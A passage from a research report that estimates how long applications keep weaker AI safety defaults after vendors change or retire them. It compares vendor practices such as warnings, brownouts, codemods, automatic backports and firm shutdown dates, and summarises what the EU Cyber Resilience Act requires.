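A changed default would be harder to catch than an obsolete library. The Cursor user's test checks whether the code compiles, and Google's checks which SDK it uses. A program that leaves out OpenAI's `safety_identifier` or a Gemini filter threshold could pass both. Coding assistants' training data probably contains many more programs without `safety_identifier` than with it, because OpenAI introduced the parameter long after developers had begun publishing code for its API. Assistants may also have learned opt-outs such as `weights_only=False` from people trying to load old files, and an assistant that copies that line gives a new application the old behaviour.

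## How long does the weaker behaviour last?

How long a weaker default lasts depends more on how many developers never replace it than on how quickly the others do. If every developer eventually acted, at the pace Kim found for retired AI models, about one application in 20 would still be unchanged after a year. If half of them never acted, more than half of applications would still be unchanged. A shutdown ends the old behaviour on a fixed date even if developers do nothing, but a pinned library or an unused safety parameter has no such date.

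Nobody appears to have measured how long the weaker behaviour lasts for safety settings. The estimates below are original calculations that use retired models and ordinary software libraries as stand-ins.

### A formula for the applications left behind

Suppose a vendor releases a stricter default or shuts down a model, and some applications haven't changed yet. The share of them still unchanged after *t* days is:

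*S(t) = n + (1 − n) × F(t)*

Here *n* is the share that never changes. The rest, *1 − n*, will change eventually, and *F(t)* is the share of them that has not yet changed by day *t*. *F(t)* starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so *S(t)* falls and levels off at *n*.

Suppose 20 of 100 applications will never change, and 45% of the other 80, or 36, have yet to change after 90 days. Then 56 of the 100 are unchanged after 90 days.

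### Fixes slow down

Of the developers in Kim's data who replaced a model after its shutdown, 9% did so within 7 days, 27% within 30 and 55% within 90. *F* is therefore 0.91, 0.73 and 0.45 on those days.

If developers made these fixes at a constant rate, the group still waiting would halve in every period of a certain length, the half-life *h*. Any one of the three figures would be enough to calculate it:

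*h = t × ln 2 ÷ (−ln F(t))*

| Period after shutdown | Still waiting at the end | Half-life, counted from shutdown | Half-life within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 7 | 91% | 51 days | 51 days |
| Days 7 to 30 | 73% | 66 days | 72 days |
| Days 30 to 90 | 45% | 78 days | 86 days |

The half-life gets longer over time, most likely because attentive developers fix their applications first, which leaves a group that is slower on average. Applying a half-life calculated from the first week to the whole year would therefore underestimate the number of applications still unfixed.

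The real slowdown is probably greater. Kim's data end in September 2026, and two of the largest retirements, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, took effect that June. These two account for more than a third of the late commits, but the data can't include any fix for them that came more than about four months late. Some fixes that will take a year are therefore missing, so the share of all eventual fixes that arrive within 90 days is probably below 55%.

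Research on libraries mostly shows the same pattern. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) followed known flaws through more than 132,000 projects in Maven, the main registry of Java packages. The times to a fix did not fit a constant rate, which would make the mean wait about 1.4 times the median. For the flawed libraries themselves, the median was 65 days and the mean 215, more than three times as long, because a minority of fixes took years.

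Rahman and colleagues found that a constant rate fitted their exposure data better than the alternatives they tried. But they measured an average over a package's dependencies, not the wait for a single fix. The fit also looks poor for npm, where the mean was 962 days and the standard deviation 684, because a constant rate would make the two equal.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes a constant rate for security patches in general, with half of them installed in about 100 days. On that assumption, 8% of systems would still be unpatched after one year and fewer than 1% after two. The paper acknowledges that some systems may never be able to install a patch, but its formula has no equivalent of *n*, so it implies that every system is eventually patched.

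### The effect of those who never change

Kim's figures on the timing of late fixes stop at 90 days, so any estimate for a full year needs an assumption. The simplest is that developers carry on at the pace of days 30 to 90, with a half-life of 86 days. That leaves 5% of the eventual migrators waiting after a year. The other possibility is that fixes keep slowing down. A standard curve for waiting times, the Weibull, passes close to all three of Kim's figures:

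*F(t) = e^(−(t ÷ 118)^0.84)*

Extending it to a year leaves 8% waiting. The table shows the results for three values of *n*. The last column assumes the steady pace.

| Share that never changes (*n*) | Unchanged after 90 days | After 365 days, steady pace | After 365 days, continued slowdown | Average days unchanged in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 8% | 110 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 24% | 26% | 161 |
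| 0.5 | 73% | 52% | 54% | 237 |

The choice of curve changes the one-year result by at most three percentage points, while raising *n* from 0 to 0.5 changes it by about 47 points. If *n* is 0.2, most of the applications still unchanged at the end of the year will never change.

A half-life can hide how many developers never act. If every developer eventually acts, half of the applications have changed after about 77 days. If a fifth never act, reaching the halfway point takes about 113 days, and if half never act, it never happens. The developers who do act are equally fast in all three cases, so a study of only those developers would report the same half-life each time.

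### What is the real value of *n*?

Kim's study can't be used to measure *n* because it includes only projects with migration commits, which leaves out projects that never migrated. A researcher could measure *n* by listing the public projects that still name a model on the day it shuts down and checking them again a year later.

The best measured stand-in for how long the weaker behaviour lasts comes from *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues. They identified GitHub projects that depended on widely used npm packages when those packages released an update, fixed a security flaw or lost their maintainers between 2015 and 2020. They followed the projects until September 2023, so each had at least 32 months to respond.

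| Event | Projects | Had responded | Had not responded | Average time taken by those that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | 3,857 | 44% | 56% | 8.5 months |
| Ordinary update | 7,916 | 17% | 83% | 10.5 months |
| Package abandoned | 2,288 | 18% | 82% | 13.5 months |

Each of these projects had at least one commit after the event, so none had been abandoned when it happened. A stricter default probably seems more urgent than an ordinary update but less urgent than a security patch, which would put *n* between about 0.6 and 0.8 for projects that have to upgrade by hand.

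Projects that accept a range of versions get a new release automatically if its version number falls within that range. Miller and colleagues excluded these projects, and put them at an additional 70% for security patches and 33% for ordinary updates. If those are shares of all exposed projects, only about 17% of the total went without the security patch, and 56% without the ordinary update. How a vendor numbers a release could therefore matter more than how diligent its customers are.

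#### Abandoned, or switched off?

Many of the projects that didn't respond had stopped all activity by 2023. Some were probably offline, in which case their old behaviour had ended too. Others may have been running on a server that nobody maintained. Those are the applications that *n* should include, but the two groups look the same on GitHub.

How researchers treat these projects can create or hide a large *n*. In their survival analysis, which estimates how the unchanged share falls over time, Miller and colleagues stopped counting a project at its last commit. This is sensible for studying active developers. But it in effect assumes that the dropped projects would have kept updating like the rest, so it understates how many unattended applications keep the old version.

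The opposite mistake is to count every inactive project as permanently unchanged. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of how long code survives, describes a similar error in an earlier version of its analysis. When a developer rewrote a line, the original no longer existed and nobody could delete it, but the analysis kept counting it as surviving. This error produced the study's most quoted result, that more than half of all lines are never deleted. An application that has gone offline can't upgrade either, and counting it as permanently running the old defaults would inflate *n* in the same way.

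Missing dates can mislead too. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) matched 832 flaws in Maven libraries with the projects that used those libraries, giving 44,450 pairs of a flaw and an exposed project. The researchers could date the adoption of the fix in only 1,677 pairs, or 4%. A missing date may mean only that they found no commit recording the change, so it would be wrong to conclude that *n* is 0.96.

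A high *n* is at least plausible, given how few developers hear about deprecations. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024) surveyed 106 developers whose packages depended on a deprecated one. More than six months after the announcement, two-thirds of them didn't know about it.

### Applying the estimate to the four routes

The formula means something different for each route by which a change reaches an application.

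| Route | When the weaker behaviour ends | Applications unchanged after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted change | When the vendor makes the change | None |
| Shutdown of a model | On the shutdown date | None run the old model, but 5% to 54% still request it |
| Shutdown of a safety check | On the shutdown date, possibly leaving no check at all | 5% to 54% have no working replacement |
| Library default, upgraded by hand | No end date | 67% to 88% |
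| Optional parameter | No end date | Not measured, but probably most |

In the earlier table, the figure ranges from 5% to 54% for values of *n* from 0 to 0.5. For an ordinary model, the true figure is probably in the lower part of that range among applications people still use, because a broken product is hard to ignore.

#### Shutdowns

The weaker behaviour can last no longer than the time between the better model's release and the old model's shutdown. For OpenAI's text-moderation models, this was 396 days. After the shutdown, *S(t)* describes how many applications still request the old model, rather than how many run it. Those requests fail unless the vendor reroutes them to a newer model.

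When the retired model was itself a safety check, shutting it down ends the weaker behaviour but can leave websites with no check at all. Suppose 1,000 websites call a moderation model that has just shut down, a quarter of them fail open, meaning they publish comments unchecked, and a fifth of the developers never fix the problem. After 90 days, 140 websites would still be publishing unchecked comments, and after a year, 60 would. The average website that fails open would spend 161 days of that first year without a filter.

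Those figures are probably optimistic because they are based on how quickly developers replace chat models. Developers whose websites fail open are likely to take longer, since their users have less reason to complain, and more of these developers may never notice.

#### Pinned libraries

For a library default, Miller and colleagues' figures provide both *n* and a timescale. With a constant rate among the projects that did respond, the shares unchanged after 12 months are:

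*Security patch: 0.56 + 0.44 × e^(−12 ÷ 8.5) = 0.67*

*Ordinary update: 0.83 + 0.17 × e^(−12 ÷ 10.5) = 0.88*

The constant rate is a simplification, but it makes little difference when *n* is this large. If the new default comes in a release that floating projects accept, the same method gives about 20% and 59% of all projects, again assuming that automatic updates are given as shares of the total.

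Developers who adopt a fix often aren't responding to the warning. Hasan and colleagues found that only 7% of a sample of discussions and proposed changes linked to adoptions mentioned the flaw. Most projects got the fix through routine updates. Projects that didn't use Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates automatically, took a median of 111 days to adopt the fix after its release. A stricter default would probably reach most pinned applications the same way, when someone next did a routine update.

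The wait is longer when the library is a transitive dependency. Half of the flawed libraries in Przymus and colleagues' data had a fixed release within 65 days of the flaw's publication. The median was 140 days for packages that used those libraries directly, 334 for packages one step further away, and 676 for packages five steps away. The delays accumulated because maintainers couldn't start until the package before theirs was fixed. Each link typically added about 40 days of its own, and maintainers at the far end of the chain were no slower than the others. An application that gets an AI SDK through a framework could therefore wait most of a year even if every maintainer is reasonably prompt. These figures cover only fixes that arrived, so they can't be used to estimate *n*.

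Nothing forces such a chain to finish. In *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*, Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2021) examined the latest release of every npm package that depended on another. In May 2019, 27% of these packages directly used a release that its maintainers had deprecated, and 54% did so through another package. Deprecated npm releases normally remain available, and the installer only shows a warning. These figures can't be used to calculate how long packages keep using deprecated releases, because npm didn't record when a release became deprecated.

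#### Optional parameters

Nobody has measured *n* or a timescale for a parameter such as OpenAI's `safety_identifier`. The nearest comparison is the study of 50 Java libraries, in which 88% of deprecated calls stayed in the code. Those developers could see a warning when they compiled their programs, but a developer who has never heard of a new parameter usually sees nothing, so *n* could well be higher. It could also be lower among large businesses, which have more to lose if OpenAI suspends their account.

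### Projects compared with traffic

All of these estimates give a weekend project the same weight as a product with ten million users, so the share of requests that still get the weaker behaviour could be much smaller or larger than the share of applications.

Imagine that 1,000 applications use a model and the ten largest send 90% of the requests. After 90 days, 560 applications are unchanged. If all 560 are small, they make up 56% of applications but send only about 6% of requests. If one of the 560 is instead a large application that sends 30% of all requests, the group's share of requests rises to about 36%.

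There is no good public evidence on which of these is more realistic. Large companies have more staff to follow announcements, but also more code to test before they change anything. Kim found that popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones, but measured popularity by GitHub stars, which reflect developers' interest rather than the number of end users. Miller and colleagues identified active projects that used an abandoned package. About half of these had no stars and only 8% had 100 or more, so a simple count of projects mostly describes small ones.

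Studies of libraries show that exposure can be very concentrated. In Hasan and colleagues' data, a tenth of the flaws accounted for 72% of the flaw-project pairs. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (2021) traced 90% of the vulnerabilities in npm packages' dependencies to 50 packages, and found that a single package exposed 213,851 others. Cogo and colleagues found that only 40 releases accounted for half of the direct uses of deprecated releases. These figures describe the suppliers of code, not the applications with the most users, but they suggest that a few popular frameworks could determine how long an old AI default survives. If one of them upgrades its SDK, thousands of applications may pick up the change at their next install; otherwise, their developers may have no easy way to get the new default.

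Requests aren't a perfect measure of harm either. A program that sorts a company's old invoices may send millions of requests that no member of the public sees, while a small counselling service may send only a few hundred a day on behalf of people in distress. A vendor could use its own logs to count the unchanged applications, their requests and, where integrators send user identifiers, their end users. Outside researchers can usually count only the applications, and only those whose code is public.

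## Which vendor practices speed migration?

Vendors move the most applications to a new version when the update arrives without developers having to edit code. A firm shutdown date also works, though many developers act only after it has passed. Warnings alone achieve little. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, and nobody appears to have measured how much any of these practices speeds adoption of AI safety defaults.

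### Warnings in code and in API responses

A library can print a warning whenever a program uses something its maintainers plan to remove. Receiving these warnings takes integrators almost no effort, but they rarely act on them. In the study of 50 Java libraries, 88% of deprecated calls stayed in the code.

Python developers had a similar experience with urllib3, a library that many programs use to make web requests. Larson's *Deprecations via warnings don't work for Python libraries* says that some outdated methods had produced warnings for more than three years. Willison's *9th December 2025* (2025) dates the warnings to April 2023, about two years and eight months before the maintainers removed the methods on 5 December 2025. The maintainers restored the methods within days because major libraries such as kubernetes-client still used them.

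By default, Python shows deprecation warnings only when the main script makes the outdated call. If a library makes it, the people running the application usually don't see the warning. The same would happen if an AI framework called a deprecated function in a vendor's SDK.

A hosted service can put the warning in its responses instead. Each response starts with headers, which are short lines of information for the receiving program. Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*, define one for this purpose in the internet standard RFC 9745. An older header, Sunset (RFC 8594), gives the date when the service is expected to stop responding. A response might contain both:

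`Deprecation: @1688169599`

`Sunset: Sun, 30 Jun 2024 23:59:59 UTC`

The number is the end of 30 June 2023, given in seconds since the start of 1970. The Sunset date must not be earlier than the Deprecation date. Neither date is a guarantee, and the service works as before until it closes.

Headers reach the running application even if the vendor's email went to someone who has left the company. But most programs ignore headers unless their developers wrote code to read them. A vendor could have its SDK read them and log a warning, although that wouldn't help applications pinned to an older SDK version.

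The Deprecation header is also harder to use for hosted AI models, because it applies to the web address that returned it, and AI providers often serve many models from one address, with the model specified in each request. A header about one old model could look like a notice that the whole service was closing. The provider would have to explain the narrower meaning in its documentation, which developers may not read. There seem to be no measurements of either header's effect on migration.

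### Planned outages and firm dates

A vendor can also switch the old service off briefly before the final shutdown, a practice called a brownout. Applications that still use it fail for a few minutes or days and then recover, so developers learn about the problem while they have time to fix it.

In 2024, PyPI used brownouts to retire four ways of requesting package data that had been deprecated for years. It chose brownouts to reach users who weren't on its announcement mailing list. In the first week, these requests failed for ten minutes of every hour. Python Infrastructure's *TLSv1.0/TLSv1.1 rolling brownouts* (2018) records a faster schedule for retiring two outdated encryption standards. Connections that used them failed for half of every hour from 3 April, two-thirds from 6 April, and all the time from 8 April.

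The evidence that brownouts speed migration is anecdotal. In *Deprecation of Legacy API*, a thread on a materials-science forum, a user called pietrof began planning a migration after hitting a "brownout day". The notice with the retirement schedule disappeared when the outage ended, so pietrof had to ask for the dates. Two more outages, of three days and a week, were due before the final shutdown in September 2025.

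Old software can hide the outage. *Impending silent breakage of pip / macOS likely to cause severe confusion*, a discussion of the 2018 change, describes an old version of Python's installer that skipped the failed connection and reported that it was "already up-to-date", even though the next line of output listed a newer version as available. The installer's developers couldn't correct this message in copies people had already installed.

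Brownouts are riskier for a content filter. If a website lets text through when the filter is down, a brownout would expose the public to unfiltered text and might not alert the developers.

A firm shutdown date seems to help developers get time to migrate. npm has a service that checks a project's libraries for known flaws, and in April 2026 the older version began to fail intermittently. Bigg (2026), in *NPM*, describes managing a team of people "freaking out" and finding no announcement in the changelog. Support staff eventually said the failures were a scheduled brownout and the service would close on 15 July. Bigg's team then had "a very good reason" to prioritize the migration. This is only one team, but the burst of repairs after Anthropic's shutdowns also suggests that developers respond to firm deadlines.

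### Automatic code rewriting

A codemod is a program that edits an application's code to suit a new library version. Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 3.4 to 4.0* gives a single command that runs all the available codemods. For example, the old SDK had a setting for the number of extra rounds in which a model could use tools, but version 4.0 counts total steps, so a codemod has to rename the setting and add one to its value.

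The guide's table lists 54 changes, of which 25 have a codemod. Most of these are renamed or removed functions. Neither of the two changed defaults has a codemod. One of them lengthened automatically generated IDs from seven characters to 16, which could cause errors in a database that allows only short IDs.

A codemod is poorly suited to introducing a stricter safety default. If it leaves the code unchanged, the new default applies and may break the application. If it writes the old value into the code to prevent this, the application keeps working but never gets the new protection. A vendor could instead use the codemod to find the affected code and ask the developer which value to use.

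When PyTorch restricted model loading, mikaylagawarecki recommended TorchFix in a forum notice. TorchFix finds calls that don't set `weights_only`, which is useful before an upgrade because the behaviour of those calls will change. After the upgrade, the main risk comes from calls that set `weights_only` to False.

#### Automated pull requests

Tools such as Dependabot open pull requests automatically, so developers only have to review and accept each update. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* Projects that received these requests upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool. Projects with more diligent developers may have been more likely to install one, so the tool's own effect may be smaller.

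Developers merged only about a third of these requests, and the researchers concluded that notifications often overwhelmed the developers. The sender may also matter. On Hugging Face, owners merged almost all the conversion requests from the company's staff but few from other people.

In July 2026, GitHub made Dependabot wait until an ordinary release is at least three days old before proposing it, so that others have time to spot malicious code. It still proposes security updates immediately. The delay is trivial compared with the usual migration lag, but it will apply to any stricter default that a vendor publishes as an ordinary release rather than a security update.

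### What AI tools add

Language models can make changes that are too varied for a codemod. In *What a Diff Makes*, Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025) gave models an application's code and a diff listing the lines that changed between two versions of a library. The models then rewrote each file to work with the new version.

The main test was a 220-change update to a program that simulates the spread of typhoid. In one run, the model located 65% of the changes and made 47% exactly as in the finished version. A second run raised the share located to 80%, and after four runs the model had made 59% of the changes exactly. Only identical edits counted, so some of its other changes may also have worked. However, the maintainers had used the same tool to produce the finished version, which probably made the tool's output look more accurate.

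Rosenfeld and colleagues also updated BriefGPT, a document-summarising application, from a 2023 version of LangChain to one from around the start of 2025. The models did best without being shown any of LangChain's code, which the researchers attribute to LangChain's popularity, since the models had seen it in training. The tests were also lenient and accepted outdated import statements. Across all the case studies, even the best combination of model and method passed an average of only 2.2 tests, partly because a single syntax error could make every test fail.

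The models were from 2024 and got one attempt at each file without running the code. Current coding agents can run the tests and fix their mistakes, so they would probably do much better.

In *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026) tested whether a model updates code correctly more often when its prompt shows how developers usually make the change. They examined 4,336 real updates to Android apps, sorted them into six categories and wrote a typical pattern for each. They then gave a model 156 update tasks, once with a standard prompt and once with the relevant pattern added. Correct updates rose from 139 to 147. The model produced only one answer per prompt, so chance could explain some of the difference.

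For changes that turn a stored value into a function or the reverse, the pattern reduced correct updates from 19 to 18 out of 23. In this category, 76% of real updates followed the pattern, compared with more than 93% in the other categories.

Most of the patterns keep the old call for phones with older versions of Android:

1. Check which version of Android the phone is running.
2. If it supports the replacement, use the replacement.
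3. Otherwise, use the deprecated call.

This keeps the app working on every phone. For a safety setting, it would also keep the weaker behaviour on older phones, even though the benchmark would count the update as correct.

AI tools mainly reduce the work of editing, which is often harder than finding the replacement. Lamothe and Shang (2018) report this in *Exploring the Use of Automated API Migrating Techniques in Practice*, after updating three Android apps. However, they couldn't find a replacement for 26% of the removed or deprecated methods they examined. AI tools also can't help developers who never heard about the change, because someone has to run them. Neither of the two recent studies measured whether integrators with such tools migrate sooner.

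### New defaults, opt-outs and backports

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, provides an example of a stricter default. Some jobs have access to a project's passwords. If such a job downloads and runs code that a stranger has proposed, the stranger can steal the passwords. On 18 June 2026, GitHub released version 7 of its tool for downloading code, which by default blocks the most common ways of downloading a stranger's code in these jobs (GitHub, 2026).

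GitHub also scheduled a backport of the same restriction to every older major version it still supported, starting on 16 July. Projects that specify `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, get the newest release of version 4, so they receive the restriction automatically. Projects pinned to an exact release or commit have to upgrade. Many developers pin this way to avoid malicious updates, so some of the most careful projects miss the automatic fix.

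GitHub hasn't published a count of the projects that received the restriction. The best available measurement is from the npm study by Miller and colleagues, which estimated that 70% of projects would receive a security patch automatically. This is the strongest evidence for any practice that gets a new version into use, though the study covers ordinary libraries. The drawback is that a job can suddenly fail even though nobody chose to upgrade. GitHub gave four weeks' notice of the backport, which at least let developers test version 7 first.

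Some jobs need to run proposed code with extra access, so GitHub kept an opt-out. It named the setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that people and automated tools could easily spot it when reviewing code. Nothing in the name of PyTorch's `weights_only=False` setting marks it as unsafe. Developers could still bypass GitHub's restriction without the opt-out by downloading the code with another command.

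Version 12 of npm, which stops packages from running scripts during installation, has a narrower opt-out. Developers can approve the particular scripts they need, and the rest stay blocked.

Before changing a default, vendors can estimate how many integrators will need an opt-out by running tests like the one Kellas and colleagues ran on popular pickle models.

#### Removing the old option

Some applications support a safer option but don't use it until the vendor removes the old one. When GitHub wanted to retire two weak methods for setting up encrypted connections, it first added a stronger one, and some traffic switched without further action. According to GitHub's *Weak cryptographic standards deprecation update* (2017), most of the traffic still using the old methods came from programs that also supported the new one. Those programs would switch when GitHub disabled the old methods,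 without any work by their developers.

The small remainder of programs would lose access at the shutdown. Programs identify themselves when they connect, and GitHub found that most of those still affected used old versions of one Java library. It planned to identify the projects and contact them directly in the roughly five months before the shutdown, but didn't report how many it reached. An AI vendor could do the same if its SDK sends a version number with each request.

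Removing an option from a library is less effective because developers can stay on the old version. Users may also force the maintainers to restore the option, as urllib3's maintainers found.

#### Deadlines set by a store or platform

An app store can require developers to update before it accepts their next release. Since 2018, Google Play has required new apps and updates to target a recent version of Android. Lamothe and Shang cite an earlier study in which about 28% of apps' references to Android functions were outdated, with a median lag of 16 months. Repeating that study today would help show whether the requirement sped up migration, but no one seems to have done so. Many AI applications run on their own websites, where no store can impose such a requirement. The model's provider could impose one by rejecting requests from old SDK versions, but this would break applications that still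 use them.

### How much notice is enough?

Longer notice gives developers more time to switch, but it also keeps a weaker model in use. Let *w* be the extra harm that the weaker model causes per application per day, and *k* the harm done when one application fails after the shutdown. *L(T)* is the share of applications that haven't switched by the shutdown after *T* days' notice. If nearly all applications keep the old model until about the shutdown date, extending the notice from *T₁* to *T₂* days is worthwhile when:

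*k × (L(T₁) − L(T₂)) > w × (T₂ − T₁)*

Longer notice prevents some failures, but it also means more days of harm from the weaker model. Kim's estimate implies that if 90% of developers are late with 60 days' notice, 78% would be late with 120. The extra 60 days would be worthwhile only if one failure did at least as much harm as about 500 days on the weaker model. Notice may well have less effect than Kim estimated, in which case a failure would have to be even more harmful to justify the extra days.

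In many retirements, the old model is about as safe as the new one, so *w* is close to zero and a long notice is the obvious choice. If the vendor discovers that a model readily helps people plan attacks, *w* could be so large that even two weeks' notice is too long. This risk is the argument for the safety exception in OpenAI's notice policy.

Integrators will probably ask for more notice than would be best for everyone, because a failed migration mainly harms them and their customers, while a model with weaker safeguards may harm people who have never used the product.

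#### When the vendor retires a safety check

The calculation changes if the old product is itself a filter. Suppose it catches 60% of harmful comments and its replacement catches 80%. A website that keeps the old filter misses 40% of harmful comments instead of 20%. If the vendor shuts the old filter down and the website publishes comments unchecked when the filter is unavailable, it misses all of them.

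Let *c(old)* and *c(new)* be the shares that the two filters catch. Let *X* be the number of days the website would have kept the old filter if it had stayed available, and *Y* the number of days it would spend with no filter after an early shutdown. Shutting down early is better only if:

*Y × c(new) < X × (c(new) − c(old))*

In this example, *Y* has to be less than a quarter of *X*. A website that would have kept the old filter for another 400 days would have to install the new one within 100. By the previous section's estimate, websites that fail open spend an average of 161 days of the first year without a filter. At that average, shutting down the old filter early would do more good than harm only if these websites would otherwise have kept it for more than about 640 days.

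Making builds fail when a safety check is unavailable doesn't always keep the check in use either. npm's old service for finding flawed libraries failed occasionally from April 2026, on nearly every request by June, and permanently from 15 July. Software builds that relied on it failed too. Rouhana (2026), in *ARTIFACTORY*, a support article from the software company JFrog, advises users of the package manager pnpm to upgrade, or to "remove the pnpm audit step" from their automated builds if they can't upgrade immediately. Removing that step gets the builds working again, but developers no longer receive warnings about flawed libraries.

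Some people who had already upgraded lost the check too. JFrog's Artifactory, which many companies use to store and distribute packages, still called the old service internally. According to Rouhana, JFrog was still rolling out a fix on the day of the shutdown, about three months after the first brownouts.

A vendor may also retire the controls that turn protections on. GitHub's *Deprecation of security-related organization API fields* (2026) covers seven settings that organisations' scripts could use to enable protections, such as scanning new projects for leaked passwords. If a script ignores errors, its owner might not notice that it no longer enables these protections.

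#### Redirecting to the replacement

A vendor can avoid much of this trade-off by redirecting requests for the old model to the new one. Every application then gets the new behaviour on the same day, and none loses its filter. But the new model may answer differently or cost more. A redirected filter may also need different thresholds, as OpenAI's moderation scores showed.

| Situation | Best choice for the vendor |
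|---|---|
| The old model does serious harm, and the new one accepts the same requests | Redirect immediately and tell integrators the same day |
| The old model does serious harm, and no compatible replacement exists | Give short notice and contact the heaviest users directly |
| The old and new models are about equally safe | Give long notice with a firm date |
| The vendor is replacing a filter with a compatible one | Publish how the scores differ, let integrators test, then redirect |
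| The vendor is closing a filter that has no compatible replacement | Give long notice and keep it running until few applications use it |

The last choice costs the vendor money and can't go on indefinitely. A filter that nobody maintains gradually gets worse at catching new kinds of abuse, but a few more months of a mediocre filter are usually better than no filter.

### Who should pay for a forced change?

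Integrators object that vendors choose the date but leave them to pay for the work and answer to their customers if something breaks. Bigg accepts that services have to close and objects only to the lack of warning. GitHub, which runs npm, could have posted a notice in its changelog with very little effort, but each affected team had to investigate the failures itself.

A vendor can also retire several products at around the same time. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which developers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and existing tests became read-only on 31 October. Several GPT-5 and o3 models are due to shut down on 11 December, so a developer who left testing to the last few weeks would also have had to find a new testing tool. OpenAI announced both shutdowns in June and published a guide to an alternative to Evals, so the overlap was inconvenient, but developers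 had time to prepare.

Vendors reply that old services cost money and can harm other users. PyPI said the requests it was retiring caused "availability issues", so a minority's delay affected everyone who installed Python packages. OpenAI says its notice periods give customers time to evaluate replacements, test their applications and migrate.

This is a good argument for closing old services eventually, but not for closing them without warning. It is also weaker when the vendor changes the terms, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 users about half the notice its policy promises. Vendors that want faster migration could take on more of the cost, for instance by charging the old price for a while after a redirect. They can also offer integrators something in return. If an organisation sends safety identifiers, for example, OpenAI may suspend a single user instead of the whole organisation.

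### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

EU law will soon give some vendors less choice. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors, including those based outside the EU. Manufacturers must:

- supply products with secure default settings, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product;
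- fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge, with a similar exception for tailor-made products;
- keep security updates separate from new features where technically feasible;
- install security updates automatically by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out;
- handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

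Under the Act's preamble, the automatic update requirement doesn't apply to products meant mainly as components of other products. An SDK would probably qualify, so integrators will still have to install new versions themselves. An integrator that sells an application in the EU is a manufacturer too, and must take care that the components it chooses don't make the application insecure.

The Act also lets a manufacturer stop fixing older versions of its software if users can move to the latest version free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their systems. A vendor whose new version forces customers to replace other software may therefore have to keep fixing the old one.

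The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The requirements on default settings and updates apply from 11 December 2027, but not to products already on the market by then unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers older products too.

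The Act concerns cybersecurity, so it could cover a default that lets a model file run hidden code, but not a filter for hateful text as such. It also largely excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially, and websites or hosted models sold purely as a service. It does cover a company's own online service if the company's product needs that service to perform one of its functions.

### The practices compared

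The table starts with the practices whose effects researchers have measured best, which aren't always the most effective ones.

| Practice | Best evidence | Apparent effect | Main cost to integrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in code | 165,216 deprecated calls in Java projects | Small: 88% stayed | Almost none |
| Releases and backports that install automatically | Thousands of npm projects | Large: about 70% would get a security patch without acting | Unexpected failures |
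| Firm shutdown date | 3,933 commits replacing AI models | Large, but mostly after the date | Failures and urgent repairs |
| Automated pull requests | 7,470 GitHub projects | Moderate: 1.6 times as many upgrades | Many requests to review |
| Longer notice | About a dozen AI retirements | Uncertain, except perhaps for a full year | Little, but others face the weaker model for longer |
| AI-assisted rewriting | Small tests of accuracy, including those by Rosenfeld and colleagues and Mahmud and colleagues | Less editing; effect on speed unknown | Checking the result |
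| New default with an opt-out | Tests of which PyTorch models would still load | Probably large among those who upgrade | Failures, or time spent on exceptions |
| Removing the old option | GitHub's description of its traffic in 2017 | Probably large for hosted services | Loss of access for incompatible programs |
| Planned outages | Individual accounts, such as those of Bigg and pietrof | Probably useful when failures are visible | Brief failures, or unchecked content |
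| Codemods | Vercel's list of the changes they cover | Less editing; effect on speed unknown | Checking the result |
| Store or platform deadlines | No measurement found | Unknown | Compulsory updates |
| Deprecation and Sunset headers | No measurement found | Unknown | Writing code to read them |
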